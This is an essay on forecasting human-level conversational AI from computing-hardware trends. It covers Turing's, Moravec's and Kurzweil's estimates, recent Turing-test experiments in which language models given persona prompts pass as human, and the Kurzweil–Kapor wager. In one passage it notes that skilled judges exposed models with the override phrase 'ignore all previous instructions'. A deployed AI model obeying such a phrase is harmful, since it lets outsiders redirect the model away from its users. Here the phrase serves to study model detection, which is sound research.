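# Forecasting human-level conversational AI from trends in computing hardware

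## The argument from faster computers to machines that converse

Since 1950 researchers have tried to predict when a computer will converse as well as a person, and many of their forecasts start from hardware. In the simplest version of the argument, forecasters assume that human conversation takes a certain amount of computing power and that computers gain power at a steady rate, then calculate the year in which computers will have enough.

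1. Computing performance per dollar keeps growing at a known rate.
2. Some amount of computing is enough for human-level conversation.
3. Someone will spend the money to put that much computing to work on conversation.
4. Suitable software, and the data to train it on, will exist by then.
5. So a forecaster can calculate the date.

The short version leaves out the premises about spending and software, which have been the subject of most of the dispute. The better-known authors included them. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, asked whether a given digital computer could play his conversation game if it had enough storage, enough speed and an "appropriate programme". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, discussed hardware, software, funding and demand separately.

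### What the terms measure

A Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. Turing put the players in a separate room and had them answer by teleprinter, so that the judge could not identify them by looks or voice. In the three-party test, the judge questions one human and one machine and then decides which is which. A judge who cannot tell them apart will be right 50% of the time. Machines have passed some versions since 2025. The forecast depends on the version chosen, because enough computing power for five minutes of small talk may not be enough for an hour of questions from an expert.

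Many hardware forecasts cover more than conversation. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) forecast when computers would be powerful enough for a humanlike robot, and Bostrom was interested in machines much smarter than people. Both based their hardware requirements on the whole brain. Turing believed that the higher kinds of thinking use only a very small fraction of the brain's storage. If something similar holds for speed, a requirement based on the whole brain is too high for a machine that only has to converse, and the forecast date is too late.

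A digital computer works in small steps. Turing gave the example of an instruction to add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. Computing performance is the number of such steps a machine carries out per second. Moravec counted in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. Researchers now mostly count in FLOP, arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second and the size of a job in total FLOP. A job of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second about 32 years. A thousand such machines would finish it in about twelve days if they shared the work perfectly.

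Price-performance, which is computing performance per dollar of hardware, rises more slowly than speed when faster chips cost more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares two chips from Nvidia, which receives most of the money spent on AI hardware. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. From the P100 to the GB300, speed doubled seven to eight times, while price-performance doubled a little over five times.

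Published price-performance figures are incomplete. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) divides the theoretical peak speed of graphics chips, the kind most used for AI, by their purchase price. It excludes electricity, cooling and infrastructure, so it understates the cost of computing. It also understates the performance available for AI, because it assumes a standard 32-bit number format, while AI training typically uses less precise and faster arithmetic. Nor does it account for better software.

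Forecasters often call the growth premise "Moore's law", which is confusing because that law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years, rather than speed or cost. Bostrom noted that it was unclear whether the law's doubling time was one year, two years or whatever the latest data showed, and proposed restating it as growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. He explained in a postscript from 2000 that supercomputers were by then gaining power mainly by joining many processors together, so the amount of computing that 100 million dollars will buy matters much more to a forecaster than the speed of a single processor.

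The machines that converse today are large language models. Each is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. During training, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of writing, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good replies. To converse, the finished model predicts the first piece of an answer, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

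Training computation is the total FLOP used to produce the model, and running computation is the FLOP per second the finished model needs to hold a conversation. Moravec already saw the advantage of separating the two. In his account, large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, would do the learning, and the makers would copy the result into many cheaper machines. The separation also means that the argument needs estimates of both. The older forecasts include only an estimate of running computation, based on the brain's operations per second, and give no figure for the training that has to come first.

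### Calculating the date

The calculation itself is one line:

**date = starting year + doubling time × log₂(computing requirement / present computing)**

The log₂ of a number is how many times one has to double 1 to reach it. If present computers fall short of the requirement by a factor of a thousand and the doubling time is two years, closing the gap takes ten doublings (a factor of 1,024), or twenty years.

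Because of the logarithm, even large errors in the requirement change the forecast date only modestly. If the true requirement is ten times higher than the forecaster thought, the date slips by 3.3 doublings, or between six and seven years. An error in the doubling time changes the whole interval proportionally. Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years across 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, and at that rate the same thousandfold shortfall takes 25 years to close.

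Bostrom's calculation gives an idea of the spread in practice. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and Bostrom's estimates for the brain ran from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. The lower figure was about six doublings away and the upper one sixteen. With doubling times of 12 and 18 months, Bostrom dated the lower requirement to between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one to between 2015 and 2024. (For the upper figure the formula gives dates a year or two earlier than the ones Bostrom printed.)

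"Present computing" is price-performance multiplied by the amount that someone is willing to pay, so the premise about spending enters the formula here. Moravec thought in 1998 that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, but that nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when real people were plentiful. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. The difference between $20 million and $1,000 is a factor of 20,000, or a little over fourteen doublings of price-performance. With a two-year doubling time, requiring the lower price adds almost 29 years to the forecast.

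Higher spending can also bring the date forward. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training computation of frontier language models, the most capable of their time, grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Ten doublings take a little over four years at that rate, compared with 25 years at the rate for graphics chips. The comparison is rough because the two series cover different years, but cheaper chips cannot explain most of a gap that large. Developers have also used far more chips to train each model. A forecaster who predicted the price-performance trend exactly but assumed a constant budget would have greatly underestimated training computation.

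### Necessary, sufficient, or a good clock

The formula has no term for software. It predicts when the hardware will be available, and getting from that date to a forecast of a machine that converses depends on whether the forecaster believes hardware is necessary, sufficient, or a good guide to timing because the other inputs advance at the same rate. People on both sides of the debate shift between these beliefs, though each needs different evidence.

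If powerful hardware is necessary but not sufficient, the formula gives only the earliest possible date. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge took roughly this position in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), calling it "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent machines before hardware is as powerful as a brain. Vinge allowed one far-fetched exception, a machine that runs on weaker hardware and thinks very slowly. Such a machine would be little use in a Turing test, where the judge is waiting for a reply. Vinge thought it more likely that developing the software would involve many false starts, so that the machines would arrive only once hardware was well past the level of the brain.

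A program that converses like a human on a computer far below the supposed requirement would refute the necessity claim. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave the opinion in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Turing had said something similar about speed, though not about storage. Parts of the machines of 1950 already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and Turing judged the problem to be "mainly one of programming". If McCarthy was right, the requirement lies below the computing power of the 1970s, and the formula gives a date when no machine could converse. But McCarthy offered no such program, and his opinion is hard to test without one, since failing to find a small program does not prove that none exists. The requirement also falls as algorithms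 improve, because it depends on the best software of the day.

Hardly anyone defends the sufficiency claim in its literal form. Even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts rely heavily on hardware trends, wrote that computational capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the argument by a group that studies AI forecasts. The version worth testing is the milder claim that researchers will soon find the software once enough hardware exists. Bostrom reported in 2005 that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, above the lower estimate for the brain, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This counts against the idea that 10¹⁴ operations per second are sufficient, but it does not show which premise was false. The estimate may have been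 too low, or the software may not have existed. The spending premise had arguably failed as well, since IBM designed Blue Gene to study how proteins fold.

Hardware trends can be used to date AI progress even if much of that progress comes from software and money, as long as these advance in step with hardware. Moravec opened by claiming that AI machines tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get access to faster hardware. Faster hardware improved software by making it practical for programs to learn. At 1 MIPS, there was no computing to spare, and programmers got the best results by crafting every detail by hand. At 100 MIPS, a learning program could set its many parameters better than overburdened programmers could. In the late 1980s, for example, software for reading printed text ran on 10-MIPS computers and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS,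 programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. If this pattern is general, faster hardware leads to better software.

Testing whether hardware trends predict AI progress requires records of both hardware and AI performance over many years, and the relation between them has to hold steady. By Moravec's account, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the computers that ran AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS, because funding shrank and research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. Moravec used this to explain why AI had made so little progress in those decades. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means that price-performance was a poor predictor of AI progress for thirty years. The computing power that researchers actually had was perhaps a better predictor, but projecting it forward requires predicting budgets as well as chips.

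*The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and finds that for frontier models this cost has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The paper attributes the fall to economic forces, more efficient hardware and more efficient algorithms. If hardware price-performance doubles roughly every 2.5 years, it improves by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, which accounts for a small part of the fall. This weakens the sufficiency claim. A forecaster could still use the hardware curve as a clock by correcting for the other gains if they arrived just as regularly, but not if they came in irregular jumps or stopped.

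A criticism can therefore refute one claim without refuting another. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, replied to Kurzweil in 2011, and AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out his argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To create that software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch, and Allen saw no exponential progress on any of these routes. (Language models later took the last route, with little help from brain science.) If Allen was right, better hardware is not sufficient for human-level AI and is not a good guide to when it will arrive, but it may still be necessary. McCarthy's opinion about old computers challenges the claim that better hardware is necessary, and Kurzweil's remark about software does not answer that challenge.

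Kurzweil and Allen disagreed mainly about how soon the software would be ready, and neither measured the rate of progress toward it. AI Impacts observes that Kurzweil describes progress in understanding the brain as fast but never compares it with hardware progress or expresses it in years, so his argument gives no reason to think that the software would be ready in time. AI Impacts finds the same gap in Allen's reply, which says that progress is slow and has far to go but cannot show whether the software would be ready by 2045 without numbers for both the speed of progress and how much remains to be done.

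## What counts as human-level conversation and which machines have reached it

Some versions of the Turing test are far harder than others. In five-minute typed chats, a simple program from the 1960s has fooled about one judge in four, and a language model has fooled almost three in four. Kurzweil made a bet in 2002 on a much harder test, with two-hour interviews, and it is still open.

### Turing's pass mark

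Turing started from a party game for three people. A man tries to pass as a woman, a woman tries to help the judge, and the judge has to say which is which. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as before. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosopher Jack Copeland in treating this comparison as the pass mark, so a machine only has to fool judges as often as the men did. If judges correctly identify the man in 80% of games, a machine that they also identify in 80% of games passes.

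Experimenters usually skip Turing's game with men and women and take 50% as the pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues played the game 37 times at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and the judges were right in 16 games, or 43%, with a margin of error from 28% to 59%. That range includes 50%, so the usual pass mark is probably not far from what Turing asked for.

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People often mistake this figure for the test's pass mark, but *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that it was a separate prediction about the machines of around 2000. In 1952 Turing said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass, so he probably didn't count the level he expected by 2000 as a pass. The figure corresponds to a win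 rate of 30% for the machine, which would also be a very low pass mark. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) measured a 27% win rate with one group of judges for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

The organisers of a 2014 event, held on the 60th anniversary of Turing's death, relied on the 70% figure when they announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed. Its character was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which Temtsin and colleagues suspect made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls asking Goostman whether it read The New Yorker. It answered that it read so many books it couldn't remember which. Marcus attributes its success to canned evasions like this and thinks it contributed nothing of lasting value to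 AI.

Turing did not specify much else, including how long the game should last. He mentioned five minutes only in his prediction, so Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit. Turing was clearer about the judges, and in 1952 he wanted a jury whose members "should not be expert about machines".

### Two-party tests and the Loebner Prize

The jury of 1952 was part of a simpler test, the two-party test, in which judges question one hidden player and decide whether it is a person or a machine. This test is easy to run online. In the web game *Human or Not?*, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a language model, and Wellyanto and colleagues report that players recognised the machines only 60% of the time. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges talked to one player for five minutes and took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human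 in 54% of conversations with it.

A figure like 54% is hard to interpret on its own, because a judge in a two-party test can call every player human, which would give every machine a perfect score. It should be compared with how often judges believe real people are human. In an earlier experiment that Wellyanto and colleagues describe, GPT-4 with its best prompt did clearly worse than real people, convincing judges in 49.7% of conversations compared with 66%.

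In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the two players is human and can compare them directly. According to Jones and Bergen, judges in earlier three-party experiments with older language models picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

The best-known contest before language models was the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019. Each year the organisers gave a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars to the best chatbot entered. They also offered $25,000 and a silver medal to a program that could fool half the judges in a three-party test, and $100,000 and a gold medal for a version of the test that required a robot body. They tried time limits from 5 to 25 minutes. No program ever qualified for silver or gold.

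### The test in the Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by instant messaging. The candidates are one computer and three human foils whom the judges do not know. Each interview lasts two hours, so each judge spends eight hours interviewing and a full trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to come across as human, and all are allowed to invent their life stories.

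To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges declare it human.
- Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or exceeds the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

A computer indistinguishable from the human foils could still easily fail a trial, because the ranking condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If the judges could only rank the candidates at random, the computer would finish in the upper half about half the time, by symmetry. Ties count in its favour, which raises its chance of meeting the condition to at most 61%. The other condition is easier. If each judge picks one of the four candidates at random as the machine, the computer has an 84% chance of fooling at least two of them.

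A session consists of at least three trials. Kurzweil and Kapor did not specify how many the computer has to pass. They left the detailed procedures to a committee of three, with one member for Kurzweil, one for Kapor and one with a middle position. The committee also chooses the judges and the foils. It does not have to choose experts, but Kapor's side has a strong reason to ask for demanding judges.

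### Experiments since 2025

The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen released their main results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in the journal PNAS in May 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge chatted with both players in side-by-side windows for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. A typical conversation had eight messages.

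Each language model received a prompt, a set of written instructions, before the conversation. The basic prompt told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt added a character: a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. After trying five prompts and seven models, Jones and Bergen picked this persona and the two models that did best with it, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. They used ELIZA and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, for comparison. The win rates over 1,023 games were as follows.

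| Machine | Prompt | Undergraduate judges | Online judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | none (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The test included ELIZA to check that the judges were trying. If they had clicked at random, they would have judged ELIZA to be human about 50% of the time, and a score near 50% for a language model would not have been evidence that it could pass as human.

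GPT-4.5's 73% is well above the 50% that guessing would produce. The judges noticed a difference between the two players, but most drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines write, and a model can fit a judge's idea of a person better than a real person does.

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. GPT-4o had only the basic prompt, so its 21% win rate is a poor guide to what it could have done. In a two-party test with a persona, judges took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time. The effect of the prompt also matters for forecasts based on hardware, because GPT-4.5 was the same trained model in both conditions, and whether it passed with the undergraduates depended on about a page of instructions.

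Jones and Bergen then tested whether five minutes had been too short by running another 396 games, each exactly fifteen minutes long, with 205 online participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges were right in 41% of games against GPT-5, 44% against Llama and 83% against ELIZA. The extra time may have helped judges a little. Llama, the only language model in both rounds, won 65% of its five-minute games against online judges and 56% of its fifteen-minute games, but the samples are small enough that chance could explain the drop.

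Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. Their judges identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, after about fourteen minutes on average. In these games, which they ran in addition to the 37 between men and women, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo played against a person. Judges and human players sat in separate rooms at the university, practised with the software beforehand, and could take as long as they liked. The study excluded students and staff from computer science and philosophy. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims of a pass are premature, and suggest that short time limits in other experiments may have led to those claims.

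A newer model did much better in an experiment without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested GPT-5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. They expected it to fail, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Thirty-six people took part online. The judge typed a question, saw the machine's answer and a person's answer side by side, and said which seemed human. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Of the 36 verdicts, 17 were right (47%), 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

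The software gave GPT-5.2 the length of the human's answer so that the model could match it. Segersven and Henttonen wanted to prevent judges from identifying the machine by the length of its answers, but they acknowledge that this may have made the imitation easier, and they did not measure by how much.

The Finnish sample is also small. Excluding undecided verdicts, judges were right in 17 of 33 games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 67%. Under the usual rule, a machine passes if judges do not do significantly better than chance, so running fewer games makes it easier to pass.

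Wellyanto and colleagues ran into the same problem with a harder test, in which a machine has to imitate a particular person. They built a system using ten years of messages by one member of their team, and asked that person's friends and colleagues to judge. In 20 rounds against the real person, the judges picked the real person 13 times. In ten rounds against a friend doing an impression, they picked the machine seven times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but judges who are right 13 times out of 20 may well be able to tell the machine from the person. Wellyanto and colleagues call their results only suggestive.

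Group conversations produced mixed results too. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models held timed discussions in which every participant judged the others. People sometimes mistook a model for a human, but the models did not pass consistently.

### Why the results disagree

The experiments with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-5.2 differ in at least the model, its prompt, the time and the judges. Nobody has run the same model under both designs, so it is impossible to say exactly how much each difference affected the results.

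GPT-4-Turbo's age probably explains a good deal of its result. It is the oldest of the language models in these three sets of experiments, and other experimenters found similar results with models of its generation. In one small experiment that Temtsin and colleagues review, judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. Temtsin and colleagues think their own result may extend to other language models because they regard recent progress as incremental, but the Finnish experiment makes that less likely.

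The prompt is the only one of the four with direct experimental evidence, because Jones and Bergen assigned it at random. It added 18 percentage points to Llama's result and 37 to GPT-4.5's. Temtsin and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a character, a student at their own university, but they also told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes. This differs greatly from the slangy persona that worked so well in Jones and Bergen's San Diego study, and nobody knows how GPT-4-Turbo would have done with that persona.

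The length of a game seems to matter less than Temtsin and colleagues suggest. In their data, it did not predict whether the judge was right, and judges were right in the four games that ended within five minutes, perhaps because something gave the machine away at once. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, longer than most of those in New Zealand, and the machine still passed. But participants in Finland spent part of that time answering other people's questions, and the average judge asked only about five. Judges in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games saw a median of 22 messages in each conversation. So the Finnish experiment shows that a machine can pass without a time limit, but gives little evidence of what happens when a judge keeps asking questions for an hour.

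The judges differed as well. In San Diego, undergraduates did better than online participants against every machine, perhaps because they could ask a supposed fellow student about campus life. Judges at the University of Canterbury had the same advantage against GPT-4-Turbo. The Finnish participants came from one university's database but ranged in age from 19 to 65, and the machine could pose as almost any Finn under 35.

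Judges' accuracy may depend more on what they say to the player than on how long they have. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. The most accurate judges were the few who typed something bizarre or used a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the player to ignore all previous instructions. It is unclear whether these methods improve accuracy or better judges happen to choose them.

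Judges in Finland often treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They cited it 23 times, and were right twice and wrong 15 times. GPT-5.2 did not write as stiffly as they assumed a machine would.

### What a pass shows

Marcus considers the Turing test a test of human gullibility. In response to the 2025 preprint, he compared the persona prompt with Goostman's teenage character, because in both cases a few minutes of slang or evasion fooled people untrained in spotting it. Fooling them, he argued, does not mean that a machine could fool a trained judge for hours. Machines have since passed in fifteen-minute games and in games without a time limit, which addresses part of his objection, but none of these experiments used trained judges for hours.

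Marcus also wrote that ChatGPT without the persona lost to ELIZA. That is true only of GPT-4o, which scored 21% to ELIZA's 23%, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4.5 scored 36% without the persona, but Jones and Bergen could not show that it did significantly better than ELIZA with either group of judges, so Marcus is right that the persona mattered a great deal.

Jones and Bergen reply that every machine, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and that developers could train the persona into a model instead of writing it down. But Bergen conceded in UC San Diego's press release on the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A newer model, GPT-5.2, seems to have less trouble with this. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write its own prompt.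 It produced a character who writes casually, forgets details and sometimes dodges the question, and it passed with that prompt.

Jones and Bergen also reply that tricks alone cannot win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it. This is only partly convincing, because if judges decide mainly by style, a stylistic trick is enough to beat a real person who writes in an unexpected way. Style was the most common reason Jones and Bergen's judges gave for their verdicts, and the Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language mostly chose the machine.

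Writing casual Finnish in a style that Finns accept as their own is still a real conversational skill, whether or not it requires much intelligence. Sociologists have used the same kind of game to test whether people can pass as members of a group they don't belong to, and Segersven and Henttonen report that judges in those studies caught the impostors most reliably by their language. Even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it difficult to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

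The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, argues that whether a machine passes depends as much on the judge as on the machine. He distinguishes "credulous" judges, ordinary people having a friendly chat, from "incredulous" ones, experts who probe for weaknesses. In his view, language models pass with credulous judges but fail with incredulous ones, because the models lack such things as intentions of their own, an organised model of the world and a concern for truth. He doesn't rule out machines gaining these, and he admits that parts of his list may already be out of date. He also thinks the models will have social consequences whether or not they pass, since people already treat them as intelligent.

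Rapaport's distinction is useful, but his incredulous judge applies a different standard from human-level conversation. That judge compares the machine with an ideally intelligent person, who has most of the features on the list, and many real people might fail that comparison. The more relevant sceptic for a forecast about conversation would know how language models behave and try to expose one, but would still recognise an ordinary person as human. None of the experiments above recruited such judges.

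Jones and Bergen now regard the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine seems, rather than a direct measure of its intelligence. In 1950, questions about chess and arithmetic looked like good ways to expose a machine. Today a judge may decide that a player is human because it does not know something, and in the San Diego study that was one of the more reliable reasons. Since passing depends on what judges expect, the same machine could pass one year and fail a few years later, once people have learned to recognize how it responds. A forecaster who wants a fixed target therefore has to specify who the judges are and how much time they get.

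### Where the wager stands

The $20,000 stake in *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The bet's listing showed no winner in April 2026. None of the published experiments could settle it, because none used the bet's two-hour interviews, three foils or ranking. Kurzweil may call for a session at any time if he raises the money for it. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, does not have to hold more than two sessions before the final one in 2029.

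Kurzweil still expects a machine to pass by 2029 and thinks the date may be conservative, according to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos*, an Argentine news article from May 2026.

Other forecasters disagree about his chances. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, and in October 2025 the 525 who had answered gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, two markets on the wager's test stood at 52% and 55% in November 2025, according to the page for *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. The questions are nearly identical, so a gap of about 30 points is a good reason not to put much weight on either site's forecast. Metaculus users also gave a median date of May 2029 for a machine to pass a long, informed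 and adversarial Turing test, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

All of these odds are at least a year old and predate the Finnish experiment by about half a year. That experiment should probably move them somewhat in Kurzweil's favour, because the machine passed even without a time limit. It is weaker evidence about two-hour interviews, in which a judge can ask far more than five questions, check earlier answers for contradictions, and try the unusual messages that the most accurate judges used in San Diego. Even a machine that withstood such questioning could lose a trial by bad luck, as the ranking calculation shows.

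## Three forecasts based on hardware: Turing, Moravec and Kurzweil

Kurzweil arrived at 2029, the year the wager ends, by estimating when computers would match the brain and when scientists would understand the brain well enough to copy it. Turing and Moravec also began with the hardware a humanlike machine would need. Such a forecast can be right about the hardware and wrong about when the machine will arrive, or the reverse, so the two predictions need separate scores.

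### Turing: a billion binary digits

Turing measured a computer mainly by its storage, which he counted in binary digits (0s and 1s). He predicted that by about 2000 a machine with roughly 10⁹ of them would play his imitation game well. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing leaned towards the low end, and he thought people probably used most of this storage to remember what they had seen, which a machine answering typed questions would hardly need to do. He would have been surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ digits, "at any rate against a blind man". This was about half the storage he estimated for the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica (2 × 10⁹ digits).

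The computer at Manchester stored about 165,000 binary digits, some 6,000 times too few. Turing thought engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ binary digits, which left a factor of 100 to gain. Storage would grow that much in fifty years if it doubled every seven and a half years. Turing gave no growth rate and didn't need one, because even slow progress would have been enough. He also thought existing machines were already fast enough.

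That left the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job:

**60 workers × 1,000 digits a day × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits**

The sixty workers would write just enough to fill the store if they took no days off and, as Turing added, threw nothing away. The calculation shows that the job was of a manageable size, but the date doesn't follow from it, since six hundred programmers could have written as much in five years. Turing seems to have picked fifty years first and then worked out how many people the job would take.

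Turing preferred instead to write a much simpler program that simulates a child's mind, and then to teach it. An experimenter would try one child program, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This resembles evolution, but Turing expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often guess how to fix it. He also saw that rewards and punishments would not be enough, because a pupil learns very little from each one. The teacher needs another way to communicate, such as a language, that conveys more information at once.

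By 2000, computers had the storage Turing had predicted, 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. According to Moravec, the supercomputers of 1990 had a billion bytes of memory, eight times as much, and by 2000 the hard disk of an ordinary home computer held more than that. But no chatbot of 2000 performed as well as he had predicted. That prediction came true fourteen years late if one accepts the 2014 claim for Eugene Goostman, and about twenty-five years late if one accepts only the San Diego experiments.

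Turing's hardware estimate was probably too low as well. Llama-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed in San Diego, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, so it would be about 400 times his figure even if each number took up only one binary digit. Nobody has shown that a program of Turing's size can pass, or proved that it can't. His point that machine parts were already faster than nerve cells has held up less well, because a brain has about 100 billion nerve cells working at once, while the computers he described carried out one instruction at a time. The earliest electronic computers did a few thousand calculations a second, and at that speed Llama would need years to produce one piece of a word.

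Turing's idea of a learning machine has held up best. The developers of a language model write a fairly short program, and training sets the model's billions of numbers. Turing expected the machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", as the people who train language models are. He also expected a machine that had learned its skills to make mistakes naturally, without special coaching. He was wrong to assume that it would need about as much teaching as a human child, since language models are trained on far more words than any child hears or reads.

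### Moravec: from the retina to the whole brain

Moravec wanted to know how much computing the brain does, and looked for a part of it whose job engineers had already programmed. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its output runs along about a million nerve fibres, each of which signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it seems to process about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in a comparable video image. This gives the computing power of a retina:

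**1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS**

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He multiplied his estimate of the retina's computing power by that ratio to get 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second, for the whole brain.

Moravec's weakest step is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. He scaled by volume, but he also gave the number of nerve cells, about 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain. Scaling by that ratio of 1,000 gives 1 million MIPS, a hundred times less, and with an 18-month doubling time the forecast date comes ten years earlier. One could defend using volume because cells in the brain have more connections than cells in the retina, and connections take up space and do much of the computing. Even so, Moravec has to assume that the tissue people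 use for talking does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the tissue that detects edges.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and concluded that the match supported his estimate.

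This is a loose check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain's figure were a hundred times higher, Kasparov would be using 1/3,000 of his brainpower on chess, which is not obviously less plausible. The check does count somewhat against the lower figure from scaling by cells, which would give Deep Blue three times the power of Kasparov's whole brain. But Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, which people don't do, so equal playing strength is poor evidence of equal computing power.

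Moravec's second check compared memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers have had about the same ratio throughout their history. However, Moravec simply assumed that each connection stores one byte.

For the date, Moravec needed a price and a growth rate. The price was his limit of about $1,000. As for growth, he reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He put the computing available to a single AI program in 1998 at 500 MIPS. From there to 100 million MIPS is a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings, and the dating formula gives these years:

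| Doubling time | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17.6 | 2015–16 |
| 18 months | 26.4 | 2024 |
| 24 months | 35.2 | 2033 |

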